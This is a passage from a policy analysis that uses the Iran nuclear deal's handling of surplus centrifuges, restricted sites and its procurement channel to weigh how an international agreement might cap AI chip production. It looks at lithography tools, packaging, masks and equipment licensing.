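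This still largely holds for a new manufacturing process. A simulation can suggest which materials and settings to try, but engineers need wafers to learn how thousands of steps interact. AI could greatly reduce the number of wafers they need. Suppose a process takes six successive runs of 16 weeks, or nearly two years. If better predictions cut that to three runs, it would take 11 months. A limit on test wafers would then cause only half as much delay, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain the same delay.

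Unlike process development, chip design happens almost entirely on computers. A team with capable AI systems could design a much better AI chip without making anything physical, and a fab could then produce it on a process that the agreement already allowed. Leaving computer modelling unrestricted would therefore be unsafe unless the agreement controlled the production of new designs.

A ban on the modelling itself would be very hard to enforce. Levite says the section of the Iran deal that banned bomb models was never implemented. Chip simulations can run on ordinary processors, which the MIRI draft would not monitor. AI systems working on chip designs would mostly run in monitored data centres, so inspectors might be able to detect them. But Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what finished AI systems are doing, and they expect it to become harder as the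 systems improve.

The most practical equivalent of the deal's prototype rule would be to require approval for each new set of masks. Mask-making is a physical step done at specialised plants, and a fab can't print a new processor without it. A country could still finish its designs in advance and order the masks on the day it left the agreement, but it would then have to wait for the masks to be made and the first chips to be fabricated and packaged.

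## What should happen to tools above the cap?

A cap on chipmaking tools would leave some owners with more machines than they were allowed to use. The 2015 deal similarly left Iran with about 13,000 surplus centrifuges. Iran put nearly all of them in storage, which made the deal easier for it to accept but meant it could rebuild its capacity quickly.

### What Iran did with its surplus

Iran kept its 5,060 permitted IR-1s running in Hall A of the Natanz plant and stored about 10,000 other IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms in Hall B, the plant's other large underground hall. The annex published by the EEAS also required Iran to remove the pipes, valves and pressure sensors that had served the surplus machines, along with the inverters that controlled their motors. Iran put this equipment in Hall B too, so the surplus machines were stored with the equipment needed to run them, next to the hall they had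 come from.

At Fordow, Iran had to strip out more, including electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps. It also removed the blocks the centrifuges had stood on in the wing it was emptying. On 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had moved the Fordow surplus to Natanz (IAEA 2017).

Stored centrifuges could leave Hall B only as one-for-one replacements for failed ones. The IAEA was to monitor the storage for 15 years, five years longer than the cap on centrifuges would last.

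The deal set stricter terms for a few items. Iran had to leave one line of IR-1s in place at the pilot plant but make it unusable, so it removed the rotors, injected epoxy resin into the pipes and took out the power, vacuum and cooling controls. At the unfinished Arak reactor, Iran filled the openings of the calandria, the vessel that would have held the fuel, with concrete.

### Why Iran would not destroy its centrifuges

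Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told CNN in January 2014 that Iran would not destroy centrifuges "under any circumstances". American officials were then describing their aim as "dismantling" parts of the programme. Common Dreams' *US Dismantling Rhetoric Ignores Iran's Nuclear Proposals* (2014) argued that this language had led American journalists to expect destruction, although Iran could reduce the danger by converting its enriched uranium to oxide while keeping every centrifuge. Conversion would have helped, but it could not fully replace limits on centrifuges because Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas.

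Later that year, American officials considered getting around the dispute by having Iran disconnect the pipes between its centrifuges, according to the New York Times report *U.S. Hopes Face-Saving Plan Offers a Path to a Nuclear Pact*. Under another proposal, described by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the surplus centrifuges would have been either stored until Iran needed them as replacements or destroyed under monitoring. The final deal put the surplus in storage and let Iran use it for replacements, but did not require Iran to destroy any centrifuges.

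Iran needed the machines as spares because IR-1s break often. They also gave Iran a way to respond if the other parties broke the deal. In July 2016 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity within 45 days if the other parties failed to keep their promises. But after the United States withdrew from the deal, Iran first responded by exceeding the limits on uranium stock and enrichment level, which took no extra centrifuges.

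Albright had wanted the surplus centrifuges destroyed. In remarks that The Tower reported, he warned that Iran could otherwise reinstall them and cut its breakout time to "far less than a year".

### How long would reinstallation take?

Before the deal, American scientists studied ways to make the centrifuges slower to reconnect. Albright's institute could not identify any method that would take Iran more than six months to reverse, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). Such measures had been tried only in North Korea, which undid many of them faster than expected.

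Heinonen thought Salehi's 45 days plausible. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, he pointed out that Iran had already made and installed more than 20,000 centrifuges and had kept the equipment intact. Only 9,156 of the IR-1s at Natanz had been enriching uranium before the deal, so returning to that number meant adding about 4,100, or 91 a day. But Heinonen thought Iran could bring back every dismantled machine in the 45 days, which would take about 244 a day. Iran removed only about 147 IR-1s a day in late 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*, and removing a centrifuge should be easier than installing one and getting it to work.

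JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran would need about 26 weeks to break out if it returned to the deal and then left again. That total included three weeks to take equipment out of storage and reinstall it. JINSA argued that Iran would need fewer machines than before because its advanced centrifuges each did more work.

### How long it took

In 2020, Iran began putting IR-2m centrifuges back into the main Natanz plant, starting with a cascade from the pilot plant. IAEA inspectors found on 27 September that Iran had dismantled the cascade, and on 11 October that it had installed the machines underground at the main plant, where the pipes were already in place. Iran began enriching uranium with them in mid-November, about seven weeks after the first of those inspections.

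On 2 December Iran told the IAEA (2020) that it would install three more cascades of IR-2ms, and it later added another two. The first was enriching by 30 January 2021, 59 days later. By 21 April all five were in place, bringing the total to six cascades with up to 1,044 machines, according to Murphy (2021). The IAEA's reports do not specify where the machines came from, but Iran had stored roughly that many IR-2ms, so most of them were probably the stored ones. If so, five years in storage had done them little harm.

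Iran thus installed about 870 centrifuges in 20 weeks, far fewer than Salehi's claim implied. It could have worked faster, but it was putting pressure on the United States to return to the deal and had no need to hurry. Not all the installed machines were running. The IAEA (2021) reported that only three of the six cascades were receiving uranium on 24 May, after sabotage had cut the plant's power in April.

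The epoxy did not permanently disable the line at the pilot plant either. At the end of October 2020, Iran had not started fitting new pipes to the line. It had finished the work by 13 February 2021, and by late May the line held 59 newer centrifuges that were enriching uranium. The epoxy had ruined the old pipes, but Iran could make new ones and reuse the building.

Filling the reactor tubes at Arak with concrete had a more lasting effect. Five years later, Iran had not resumed building the reactor to its original design, according to the IAEA (2021). But in January 2019 Salehi said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought duplicates of those tubes, and destroying a part gains little time if its owner has a spare.

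### What storage cost in breakout time

By the ideal formula, 5,060 IR-1s starting with 300 kg of reactor-grade uranium would need 10.4 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, assuming Iran added no machines. Iran would need a little over six months if it also reinstalled 870 IR-2ms over the first 20 weeks, as it did in 2020–21, and each began enriching at 5 SWU a year as soon as it was installed. It would need a little over four months if it instead reinstalled its 10,000 stored IR-1s as fast as it had removed them.

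Storing the surplus instead of destroying it could therefore have shortened the warning time by four to six months. The official one-year estimate may already have included some of this loss, since the Strategic Simplicity model assumes that Iran adds two cascades a month. Even destroying the surplus would not have preserved the full warning time forever, because Iran could have built new centrifuges.

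Storage gave governments early warning. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* notes that the IAEA would immediately detect an attempt to take machines out and reinstall them. But this warning depended on inspectors, who lost access to the storage recordings in February 2021. After the strikes of June 2025, nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had in storage, according to the Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. That added another unknown to estimates of breakout time.

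### Moving and restarting a lithography tool

An EUV tool is far harder to move than a centrifuge. ASML's standard model weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in about 40 freight containers. A country that stored 100 of them away from its fabs would have to bring back about 4,000 containers, which satellites and informants would almost certainly notice. Immersion tools are smaller, and a country would need only a few of them to print AI processors, so it could bring back enough in far fewer containers.

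The best guide to how long reassembly takes is how long new tools take to set up. Rapidus, the Japanese chipmaker, received its first EUV tool in December 2024, printed its first pattern on 1 April 2025 and announced working test transistors that July. Intel finished assembling a High-NA tool in Oregon about four months after the first shipment, and then had to calibrate it. Both companies had ASML's help, which a country that had just broken an agreement would probably lose. But a company such as TSMC has run these machines for years and would be restoring a process it already knew.

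Restarting a tool that has stayed in place should be much quicker. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company took about six weeks to return to near-normal output. That fab had no EUV tools, and it had been idle for days rather than years. An EUV tool's mirrors work in a vacuum and degrade when exposed to moisture or other contamination, so owners would have to keep stored machines clean and dry. The trade in used lithography systems suggests that owners can do this, at least for older types.

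### Five ways to treat surplus tools

Owners could keep surplus tools under seal at or near the fab, either assembled or dismantled. They could also give up key modules, send whole machines abroad, let ASML disable the tools remotely, or destroy them. No known proposal compares these options, so the delays below are rough estimates.

Take the country from the earlier table that has no usable chips and whose fabs can make 20,000 H100-equivalents a month. It would need 19.5 months to make the 290,000 it needs for the example training run. Now give it one surplus EUV tool that can print 270,000 processors a month, and suppose that it can supply enough memory, packaging and other fab equipment to match. If it takes d months to bring the tool back, and the first chips follow five months later, then

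20,000 × (T − 5) + 270,000 × (T − 5 − d) = 290,000

which gives a breakout time T of about 6 + 0.93d months. Once d exceeds 14.5 months, the tool comes back too late to matter.

| Treatment of the surplus tool | Time to bring it back | Chip breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Left ready to run | None | 6 months |
| Sealed in place | 1 to 2 months | 7 to 8 months |
| Dismantled and stored nearby | 4 to 7 months | 10 to 12.5 months |
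| Mirrors removed and held abroad | 1 to 2 months with hidden spares, otherwise years | 7 to 8 months, or 19.5 |
| Disabled remotely | Unknown, perhaps 1 to 12 months | 7 to 17 months |
| Whole tool held abroad | Years, unless the host returns it | 19.5 months |
| Destroyed | Years, unless ASML supplies another | 19.5 months |

Leaving a single surplus tool ready to run would cut the warning time by more than two thirds. With many surplus tools, production would be so fast that breakout would take little more than five months plus the time needed to bring those tools back into use. How surplus tools are handled could therefore matter more than the exact level of the cap.

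Owners would probably prefer to have their tools sealed in place, because moving such expensive machines risks damaging them. But sealing would delay a breakout the least. Dismantling the tools and storing them nearby, which is closest to what Iran did, would delay a breakout by several more months and make it easier to see.

Removing the mirrors from an EUV machine would cost its owner less than giving up the whole machine. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML, and no other company is known to make ones good enough for commercial EUV production. The deal did something similar at Arak, where Iran disabled the reactor vessel and kept much of the rest for a redesigned reactor. But Iran had duplicates of the vessel's tubes, so inspectors would need to account for every spare mirror before relying on this approach.

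Holding whole tools abroad would work only if both sides trusted the host. The Netherlands has the expertise to maintain them and no fabs that could use them to make advanced processors. But the Dutch government already blocks exports of EUV tools to China, so China would have little reason to expect its immersion tools back.

Destroying tools above the cap is the hardest option to reverse, but the added warning time lasts only if the agreement also controls new tools. ASML plans to have capacity for more than one standard EUV tool a week in 2026, so a country that could still buy from ASML might replace a few destroyed machines within months.

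### What ASML could switch off

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV tools remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. The range in the table is so wide because neither company is known to have explained how the shut-off works or how long someone with physical control of a machine would need to undo it.

A shut-off command might also fail to arrive, because a government planning to break an agreement could first disconnect its tools from outside networks. Tools that stopped unless they regularly received a new authorisation would be safer, but this design would give whoever issued the authorisations power over much of the world's chip supply, and give hackers a reason to attack the system. EUV tools also need frequent servicing and parts from ASML, so losing that support would reduce their output over time even without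 a shut-off. However, a training run that needs only a few weeks of one tool's output might not be affected.

The shut-off would also do little about China's existing capacity, because Bloomberg's report was about EUV tools and Chinese fabs make AI processors with immersion tools. An agreement that relied on remote disabling would mainly restrain fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would leave control with a Dutch company that depends on American technology.

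Storing modules in a third country under agreed release rules might suit both sides better. If either the United States or China withdrew from the agreement, for example, the other could get its modules back. Each country would keep some of the insurance that Iran got from Hall B, but would need months to reassemble and requalify its tools before using them.

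## Would it help to confine AI chip production to named fabs?

Confining AI chip production to named fabs would make some violations easier to recognise, but on its own it would add little warning time, because a fab that makes only phone processors keeps nearly everything it needs to make AI processors. Similarly, the 2015 deal turned Iran's underground plant at Fordow into a research centre but left more than a thousand centrifuges in place, and Iran was enriching there again three days after uranium arrived.

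### One site for enrichment

The annex published by the EEAS made Natanz the only permitted site for uranium enrichment and enrichment research for 15 years. Iran also could not install centrifuges or related equipment at any site not named in the deal, even to separate isotopes of other elements. A centrifuge cascade in an unlisted building would have been a violation regardless of its stated purpose.

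Without such a rule, a country can add enrichment plants as long as it declares them. By June 2025 Iran no longer accepted the rule, so when it announced a new plant at Isfahan, the IAEA responded by arranging an inspection. Under the deal, the plan itself would have been a breach.

The site rule mattered most for Fordow. Iran built the plant in secret in the 2000s, and the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009. It lies under an estimated 80 metres of rock and soil, according to The Independent. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, matched Fordow's entrances to a drawing from the nuclear archive stolen from Iran and concluded that the plant had begun as part of a weapons programme.

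Fordow's location was a bigger problem than its centrifuges. Its 1,044 IR-1s had about a fifth of the capacity of the 5,060 at Natanz. By the ideal formula, adding them to those at Natanz would have cut breakout time from 10.4 months to 8.6. But warning is useful only if governments can act on it, and few countries could destroy a plant as deep underground as Fordow. The United States used 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

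### How far did the conversion get?

Iran emptied one wing of Fordow and kept six cascades in the other. Two of them had never held uranium, and Russia was to help Iran adapt these to produce stable (non-radioactive) isotopes. The other four kept all their equipment except the pipes that could link one cascade to the next to help with higher enrichment. Two of these four stood idle, and the other two were to keep spinning without uranium until the isotope cascades were ready.

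They were not ready by November 2019, nearly four years into the deal. The Russian state company TVEL had been working on them since 2017 and planned to make xenon and tellurium isotopes for medicine, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*.

Reversing the conversion was much faster. The IAEA found uranium at Fordow from 6 November 2019, and Iran began enriching it on 9 November in the two cascades that were already spinning. It started enriching in the two idle cascades on 25 November. An Iranian spokesman had said that the remaining 348 machines would be used for medical isotopes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*. By 22 January 2020 these machines were enriching uranium for the first time, so Iran had put all 1,044 centrifuges to work on uranium within eleven weeks.

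Russia's involvement did not prevent this. TVEL suspended its work in December because traces of uranium in the air and equipment would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. It would not resume until Iran dismantled the enriching cascades and cleaned the hall. TVEL may also have stopped because the United States was about to end the sanctions waiver that let foreign companies work at Fordow.

The speed was foreseeable, since Albright and Pabian had warned in May 2018 that Fordow was "largely intact" and could reopen at short notice. A month earlier, Iran's nuclear chief had said that the plant could return to 20% enrichment in four days, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Continues to Advance Nuclear Program*. Iran did not resume 20% enrichment there until January 2021, when it ran the cascades in linked pairs, an arrangement that the deal had tried to prevent.

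Fordow later became Iran's main source of 60% enriched uranium. Between 8 February and 16 May 2025 it produced 166.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, compared with 19.2 kg at the Natanz pilot plant, according to the IAEA. Fordow was making over 34 kg of 60% uranium a month, which after further enrichment would be enough for one bomb every five or six weeks. The 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges were still there, making 20% uranium. Iran had also filled the emptied wing with eight cascades of the more powerful IR-6, five of which were in use.

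Iran eventually refilled the stripped wing, but that took longer than resuming enrichment in the other one. In early 2020, when all 1,044 centrifuges left at Fordow were enriching uranium, the plant was still using only one wing. Removing the equipment therefore gained more time than repurposing it. The ban on uranium at Fordow gave inspectors a clear violation to report, though three days was too short for any government to respond.

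### Could a phone fab switch to AI chips?

A named-fab rule would let inspectors concentrate their most intrusive checks, such as measuring yields, on the few plants that make most AI processors. Other advanced fabs would still need inspections because they would keep their machines. They would resemble Fordow, where the IAEA could ask for access every day to confirm that there was no uranium.

Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, and their draft agreement would monitor plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab where chips cannot be tracked. Both approaches depend more on inspection than on a list of sites.

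A fab can change products quickly. TSMC made nearly 12,000 products in 2024, and its fabs work on many at once. Wafers move around an advanced fab in boxes of up to 25, and the control system selects the masks and machine settings for each batch. If the fab already has the masks for an AI processor and has tested the design on its process, it can start making the processor with the next batch. It would have to use new wafers, because those in production already have the old product's circuits on them. But the five-month ramp-up in the breakout formula already includes that wait, so leaving a fab off the list would add almost nothing to the breakout time.

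The switch would reduce yield, because a large processor is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−AD)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre and an H100 about 8.1. If 90% of the phone processors work, the formula gives about 43% for the H100s, or roughly 25 per wafer. Manufacturers can raise the usable share by selling dies with the faulty parts disabled.

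Even at that yield, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, which is small by TSMC's standards, could print the 290,000 processors for the example training run in a little over two weeks. Breakout would take about five and a half months if memory and packaging kept pace.

In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report that China's SMIC has already used its 7-nanometre class of processes to make both Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B AI processor. Unlike uranium and medical isotopes, phone and AI processors can share a production line without either spoiling the other.

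The US Entity List shows how a list of names can fail. Companies on it need a licence to receive American technology, while unlisted companies face fewer restrictions. Patel and colleagues describe an unlisted company, Pengjin, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced processors. They argue that China can create companies faster than American officials can list them, and that the United States should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. They favour tighter controls, and their evidence that neighbouring fabs share equipment is mostly circumstantial. Still, a rule that depends on which building a machine is in will be weak if the owner can move the machine or the wafers.

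A list of permitted fabs would avoid part of this problem, because a new fab would not be allowed to make AI chips unless the parties added it to the list. But this would restrict only what the fab made, not its capacity.

### Masks, memory or packaging?

A ban on making AI chips at other fabs would be clear only if the parties agreed on what an AI chip was. American export rules from October 2023 give each chip a performance score and set one of their main limits at 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a fast phone processor of that year under 300, so the limit easily separates them. Products in between are harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored just above the limit, and Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China.

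One option is to regulate the masks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests inspections to confirm that fabs make only authorised designs. An unlisted fab would then be allowed to keep its tools but not to hold masks for AI processors. If it had to order a set after its government broke the agreement, getting them would probably take weeks to a few months. But a mask is a glass plate about 15 centimetres square, and 80 of them weigh less than 30 kg, so a government could hide a complete set in advance far more easily than a lithography tool.

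High-bandwidth memory (HBM) offers a stronger barrier, because phone processors don't use it and a factory that makes only ordinary memory needs extra equipment to connect chips vertically and stack them. An agreement could allow stacking only at named plants. Memory makers already produce both ordinary memory and HBM, though, so inspectors would have to find any stacking equipment that a company kept outside those plants.

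Packaging is probably the best place for a site rule. The agreement could forbid any unlisted plant from joining high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to a processor, much as the Iran deal let Fordow keep centrifuges but no uranium. Fabs that make phone processors could keep operating, and a phone packaging plant would have no ordinary reason to hold HBM. Because TSMC dominates this kind of packaging, the first list would be short.

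A country with no such plant would also need time to build one. TSMC bought a former display factory in Tainan in August 2024 to convert for advanced packaging and planned to start production about a year later. A country that took as long could print processors while it waited, so its breakout time would be a little over a year instead of five and a half months. A less experienced company might need longer.

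This gain disappears if the country already has a named plant with enough capacity, because its government could order that plant to work at full speed, as Iran could have done with Natanz. A site rule therefore needs either a cap on capacity at each named plant or an arrangement that keeps fabrication and packaging in different countries. TSMC's Arizona fab, for example, began producing Nvidia's Blackwell processors in 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

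Some AI chips don't need HBM. Gaming cards use memory soldered to the board beside the processor, and they can train AI models, though less efficiently in large groups. A country cut off from advanced packaging could build AI chips the same way. An agreement would have to count these cards above some level of performance, and ordinary electronics factories can assemble them.

### The risks of depending on a few sites

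Most AI chip production already depends on Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes. So far TSMC has recovered quickly. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, more than 70% of its tools were working again within ten hours. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 was closer to its Tainan fabs and cost it about NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance. A stronger earthquake directly beneath the fabs could do far more damage.

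A blockade could last longer. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in 2025 it kept only about eleven days' supply of natural gas, its largest source of electricity. China, which claims the island, could therefore stop the fabs by cutting off fuel, without damaging them. Deliberate attack is also easier when there are few targets. The strikes of June 2025 hit all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants.

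Under a tight cap, losing several months of AI chip production would matter less than it would today. Installed chips would keep working, and the agreement would already be limiting new supply. The greater loss would be the phone and computer processors made at the same fabs. This is another reason to apply the site rule to packaging, since other fabs could then keep making those processors.

Naming more sites would reduce the risk, but they would need spare capacity to replace the output of one that failed. For n equal plants to maintain the permitted output after losing any one of them, their combined capacity must be n/(n − 1) times that output. That is twice the permitted output for two plants, 1.5 times for three and 1.25 times for five. If all the plants were in one country, its government could use the spare capacity to break out faster. Placing them in different countries would avoid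 this, unless those countries left the agreement together.

The United States, the EU and Japan are already paying to spread chip production, though their aim is secure supply. The American CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies, including support for TSMC's Arizona fabs. The EU's target for 2030 is 20% of world chip production by value, but its auditors expected in 2025 that it would reach less than 12%. Japan has subsidised Rapidus and a TSMC fab in Kumamoto.

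These programmes could continue under a rule that applied only to packaging with HBM, but every new advanced fab would give its host country more processors to package if the agreement collapsed. The United States also wants advanced packaging at home, so that a crisis around Taiwan could not cut off its supply of AI chips. That would give one country both main stages of AI chip production. Keeping the stages in separate countries would give more warning of a breakout, but a blockade or earthquake in either country could then stop production.

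## Who would approve new tools and spare parts for a capped fab?

A capped fab would still need spare parts, regular service and sometimes a new machine. Under the 2015 deal, governments that wanted to sell Iran sensitive equipment had to apply through a "procurement channel", which handled only 52 applications in almost nine years. A chip version would receive many more applications, so it would probably work best by approving routine supplies a year at a time, as the United States now does for South Korean fabs in China, and examining new tools and upgrades one by one.

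### How the Iran channel worked

Before 2003 Iran obtained much of its nuclear equipment secretly, through front companies, universities and diplomats. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal in July 2015, was meant to bring this trade into the open. It required governments to get the Council's approval before they or their companies supplied Iran with certain goods and services.

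According to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), the rule covered everything on two international control lists, one for nuclear equipment and one for "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Governments also had to apply for any other item they thought could help Iran break the deal, and for related training, financing and technical help. A single application could cover a machine and its later maintenance.

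Some trade required only a notice. Governments that helped Iran convert Fordow, redesign the Arak reactor or exchange surplus uranium had to notify the Council and the Joint Commission ten days in advance. Those that supplied equipment for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, had to notify the Council within ten days of supplying it.

The exporting government had to apply on the company's behalf. It named the item, the seller, the buyer, the purpose and the place of use, and attached a certificate from Iran's atomic energy organisation or, if the purpose was not nuclear, from Iran's industry ministry. The application then went through up to four stages.

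| Stage | Who acted | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Procurement Working Group, made up of the deal's parties | 20 working days, or 30 if a member asked for more time |
| Request to reconsider a rejection | Any two members of the group | 5 working days |
| Second review | Joint Commission | 10 working days |
| Final decision | Security Council | 5 working days |

One objection was enough to block an application in the working group, and the Joint Commission could reverse the rejection only by consensus. The United States could therefore stop any sale while it was in the deal. But if a member had asked for more time and nobody had objected after 30 days, the application went forward with a positive recommendation, according to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016). The recommendation then took effect unless the UN Security Council adopted a resolution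 rejecting it within five working days (UN Security Council, 2016). Any permanent member could veto such a resolution.

An application that went through every stage could take ten weeks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal’s Procurement Channel* argued that the deadlines were too short for governments to establish that an Iranian buyer had no military links.

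After delivery, the exporting government had to be able to check where and how Iran was using the item. The two governments agreed on how to check, and the Joint Commission could lend the exporting government experts.

### What went through the channel, and what went around it

By December 2024, the Council had approved 37 of the 52 applications and rejected five, and governments had withdrawn the other ten. Frazier (2024), the Council's coordinator for the resolution, gives these figures in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*. Only five governments had ever applied, and an application took 50 days on average. Most applications came early, with 44 already counted five years before by Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2019) in *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*. The working group still kept meeting, and had met 99 times by May 2025, according to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report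 of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

The procurement channel received far fewer requests than many officials had expected. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, written in 2018, gives several reasons. Banks were reluctant to finance trade with Iran, and some exporters probably didn't know about the channel. Iranian buyers also kept using the smuggling networks they had built under sanctions, which made foreign companies even more wary of them. Then the United States left the deal and brought back sanctions that covered much of this trade. Applications fell from 13 in one six-month reporting period to five in the next, though the numbers are too small to show that the sanctions were responsible.

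The channel probably prevented more deals than the five it rejected. Kazakhstan, for example, considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium but did not apply because other governments told it they would not approve the sale.

Other goods seem to have bypassed the channel. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments bound for Iran, containing 40 pieces of tungsten, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, which can measure isotopes. The United States reported that Iran had also obtained carbon fibre and about 50 tons of aluminium alloys without approval.

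These cases were still mostly unresolved that December, according to the Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement*. The countries that made the tungsten and capacitors said that neither needed approval. The country that made the spectrometer said it did need approval, but was still reviewing the case. The UN had no further information about the titanium rod and had reached no conclusion on the carbon fibre or aluminium. Nobody independent checked the manufacturing countries' answers, although those countries had an interest in clearing their own exporters.

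Since the snapback of September 2025, governments have disagreed about which rules apply. According to FDD (2025), Britain, France and the United States say the old UN sanctions, which ban nuclear trade with Iran, are back. Russia and China say the snapback was invalid and all the UN restrictions ended on 18 October 2025. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) recorded no new applications in the second half of that year.

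A chip agreement would do better to keep its approvals outside the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The UN Secretariat restored the website and sanctions list of the committee that oversees the old sanctions on Iran, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China deny that the committee exists, and Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how this dispute delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's committees. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* transcript records that in July 2026 the Council had to vote before it could discuss Resolution 2231.

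### What a chip channel would need to cover

A channel that covered only complete lithography tools would leave out much of what can raise a fab's output, including upgrades and service. ASML's upgrades made its standard EUV tool 18% faster after launch. If better service keeps a tool working 90% of the time instead of 75%, the tool processes a fifth more wafers. Together, the two changes would let a fab with 100 tools produce as much as it previously could with 141.

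The rules in this table adapt the deal's treatment of centrifuges and spare parts. They do not come from a published proposal.

| Item | How it affects output | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Adds capacity | Individual approval, after an old tool of equal capacity leaves |
| Upgrade, including software | Makes a tool faster or more precise | Individual approval, with a matching cut elsewhere in the fab |
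| Light source | A stronger one shortens each exposure | Replacement at the same power |
| Mirrors and lenses | Keep a tool working, and spares could supply a secret one | One-for-one replacement, with the old part returned |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer | A more sensitive one needs less light, so printing is faster | Deliveries to match permitted production |
| Field service | Increases the time a tool can work | Annual permit, with inspectors receiving the service records |

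The Iran channel's case-by-case review would be far too slow for most requests for tools, parts and service. ASML alone expected to be able to make about 195 EUV and immersion tools in 2026, nearly four times the number of applications Iran's suppliers made in almost nine years. Service would add many more requests. Fedasiuk and Torres report for the American Enterprise Institute that China has several hundred immersion and other DUV tools, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. Servicing 300 tools would take about 600 visits a year. A broken tool that waited 50 days for approval of a spare part would lose nearly a seventh of its yearly output.

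A capped fab could use a version of the deal's notice-only category. Suppliers could replace a part with an identical one without prior approval if they reported it within ten days, and inspectors could check a sample of the reports. Anything that increased capacity would still need approval in advance.

### Annual licences for foreign-owned fabs in China

The closest existing practice is US licensing of chipmaking equipment for foreign-owned fabs in China. After the United States restricted exports of this equipment to China in 2022, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC received a standing exemption for their fabs there, called validated end-user status. It ended on 31 December 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. They must reapply each year from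 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). The Commerce Department had presented the plan to Korean officials as a "site license", according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025).

The licences have a similar purpose to a cap. *U.S. replaces open-ended China fab access with annual licenses* (2026), a summary by the components supplier IBS Electronics, reports that American officials indicated the licences should maintain current production but not allow expansion or major technology upgrades.

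An annual licence has an advantage over the Iran channel because officials can see everything a fab wants to buy together. Forty separate applications for parts might each look harmless, even if the parts would combine to make an extra tool. A yearly list would make that combination easier to notice.

But an agreement would need to define "current production" numerically, because replacement parts often perform better than the originals and a fab could gradually gain capacity without a major upgrade. The agreement could record each fab's baseline in wafer starts, as the CHIPS Act guardrails do, and require the fab's full-speed capacity to be measured again before its licence is renewed.

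The American system also gives the United States sole power to decide what Samsung and SK Hynix may bring into China, whereas Iran had a seat in the group that reviewed its purchases. The United States could refuse a renewal for reasons unrelated to a fab's output. China would be very unlikely to accept this arrangement for its own fabs under a treaty.

### Limits on servicing

The Netherlands bans EUV exports to China, but as of April 2026 ASML often serviced immersion tools on site there, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Its report urges Congress to press the Dutch government to end this service for any machine that can make near-frontier chips. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban sales and servicing of key chipmaking tools for China, including immersion tools. It would allow a set time for talks with allies before the United States acted alone. The United States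 could pressure ASML through American parts, since Cymer makes light sources in California for ASML's machines.

The report also describes how supplier countries can undermine export controls by adopting them at different times. The United States tightened its controls in 2022, but the Netherlands did not fully extend its own to advanced immersion tools until September 2024. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime and accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion tool sales in 2024.

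Software has been hard to control too. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that could adapt DUV tools for repeated exposure, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own ways of making 7-nanometre chips on ASML's older machines.

Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China could buy components through other countries and assemble them at home, but would control complete tools first and leave most components to later legislation, because building a tool from parts is much harder than buying one. That order makes sense for export controls, but a cap would need to cover components from the start, because a fab that already has tools can use parts to speed them up.

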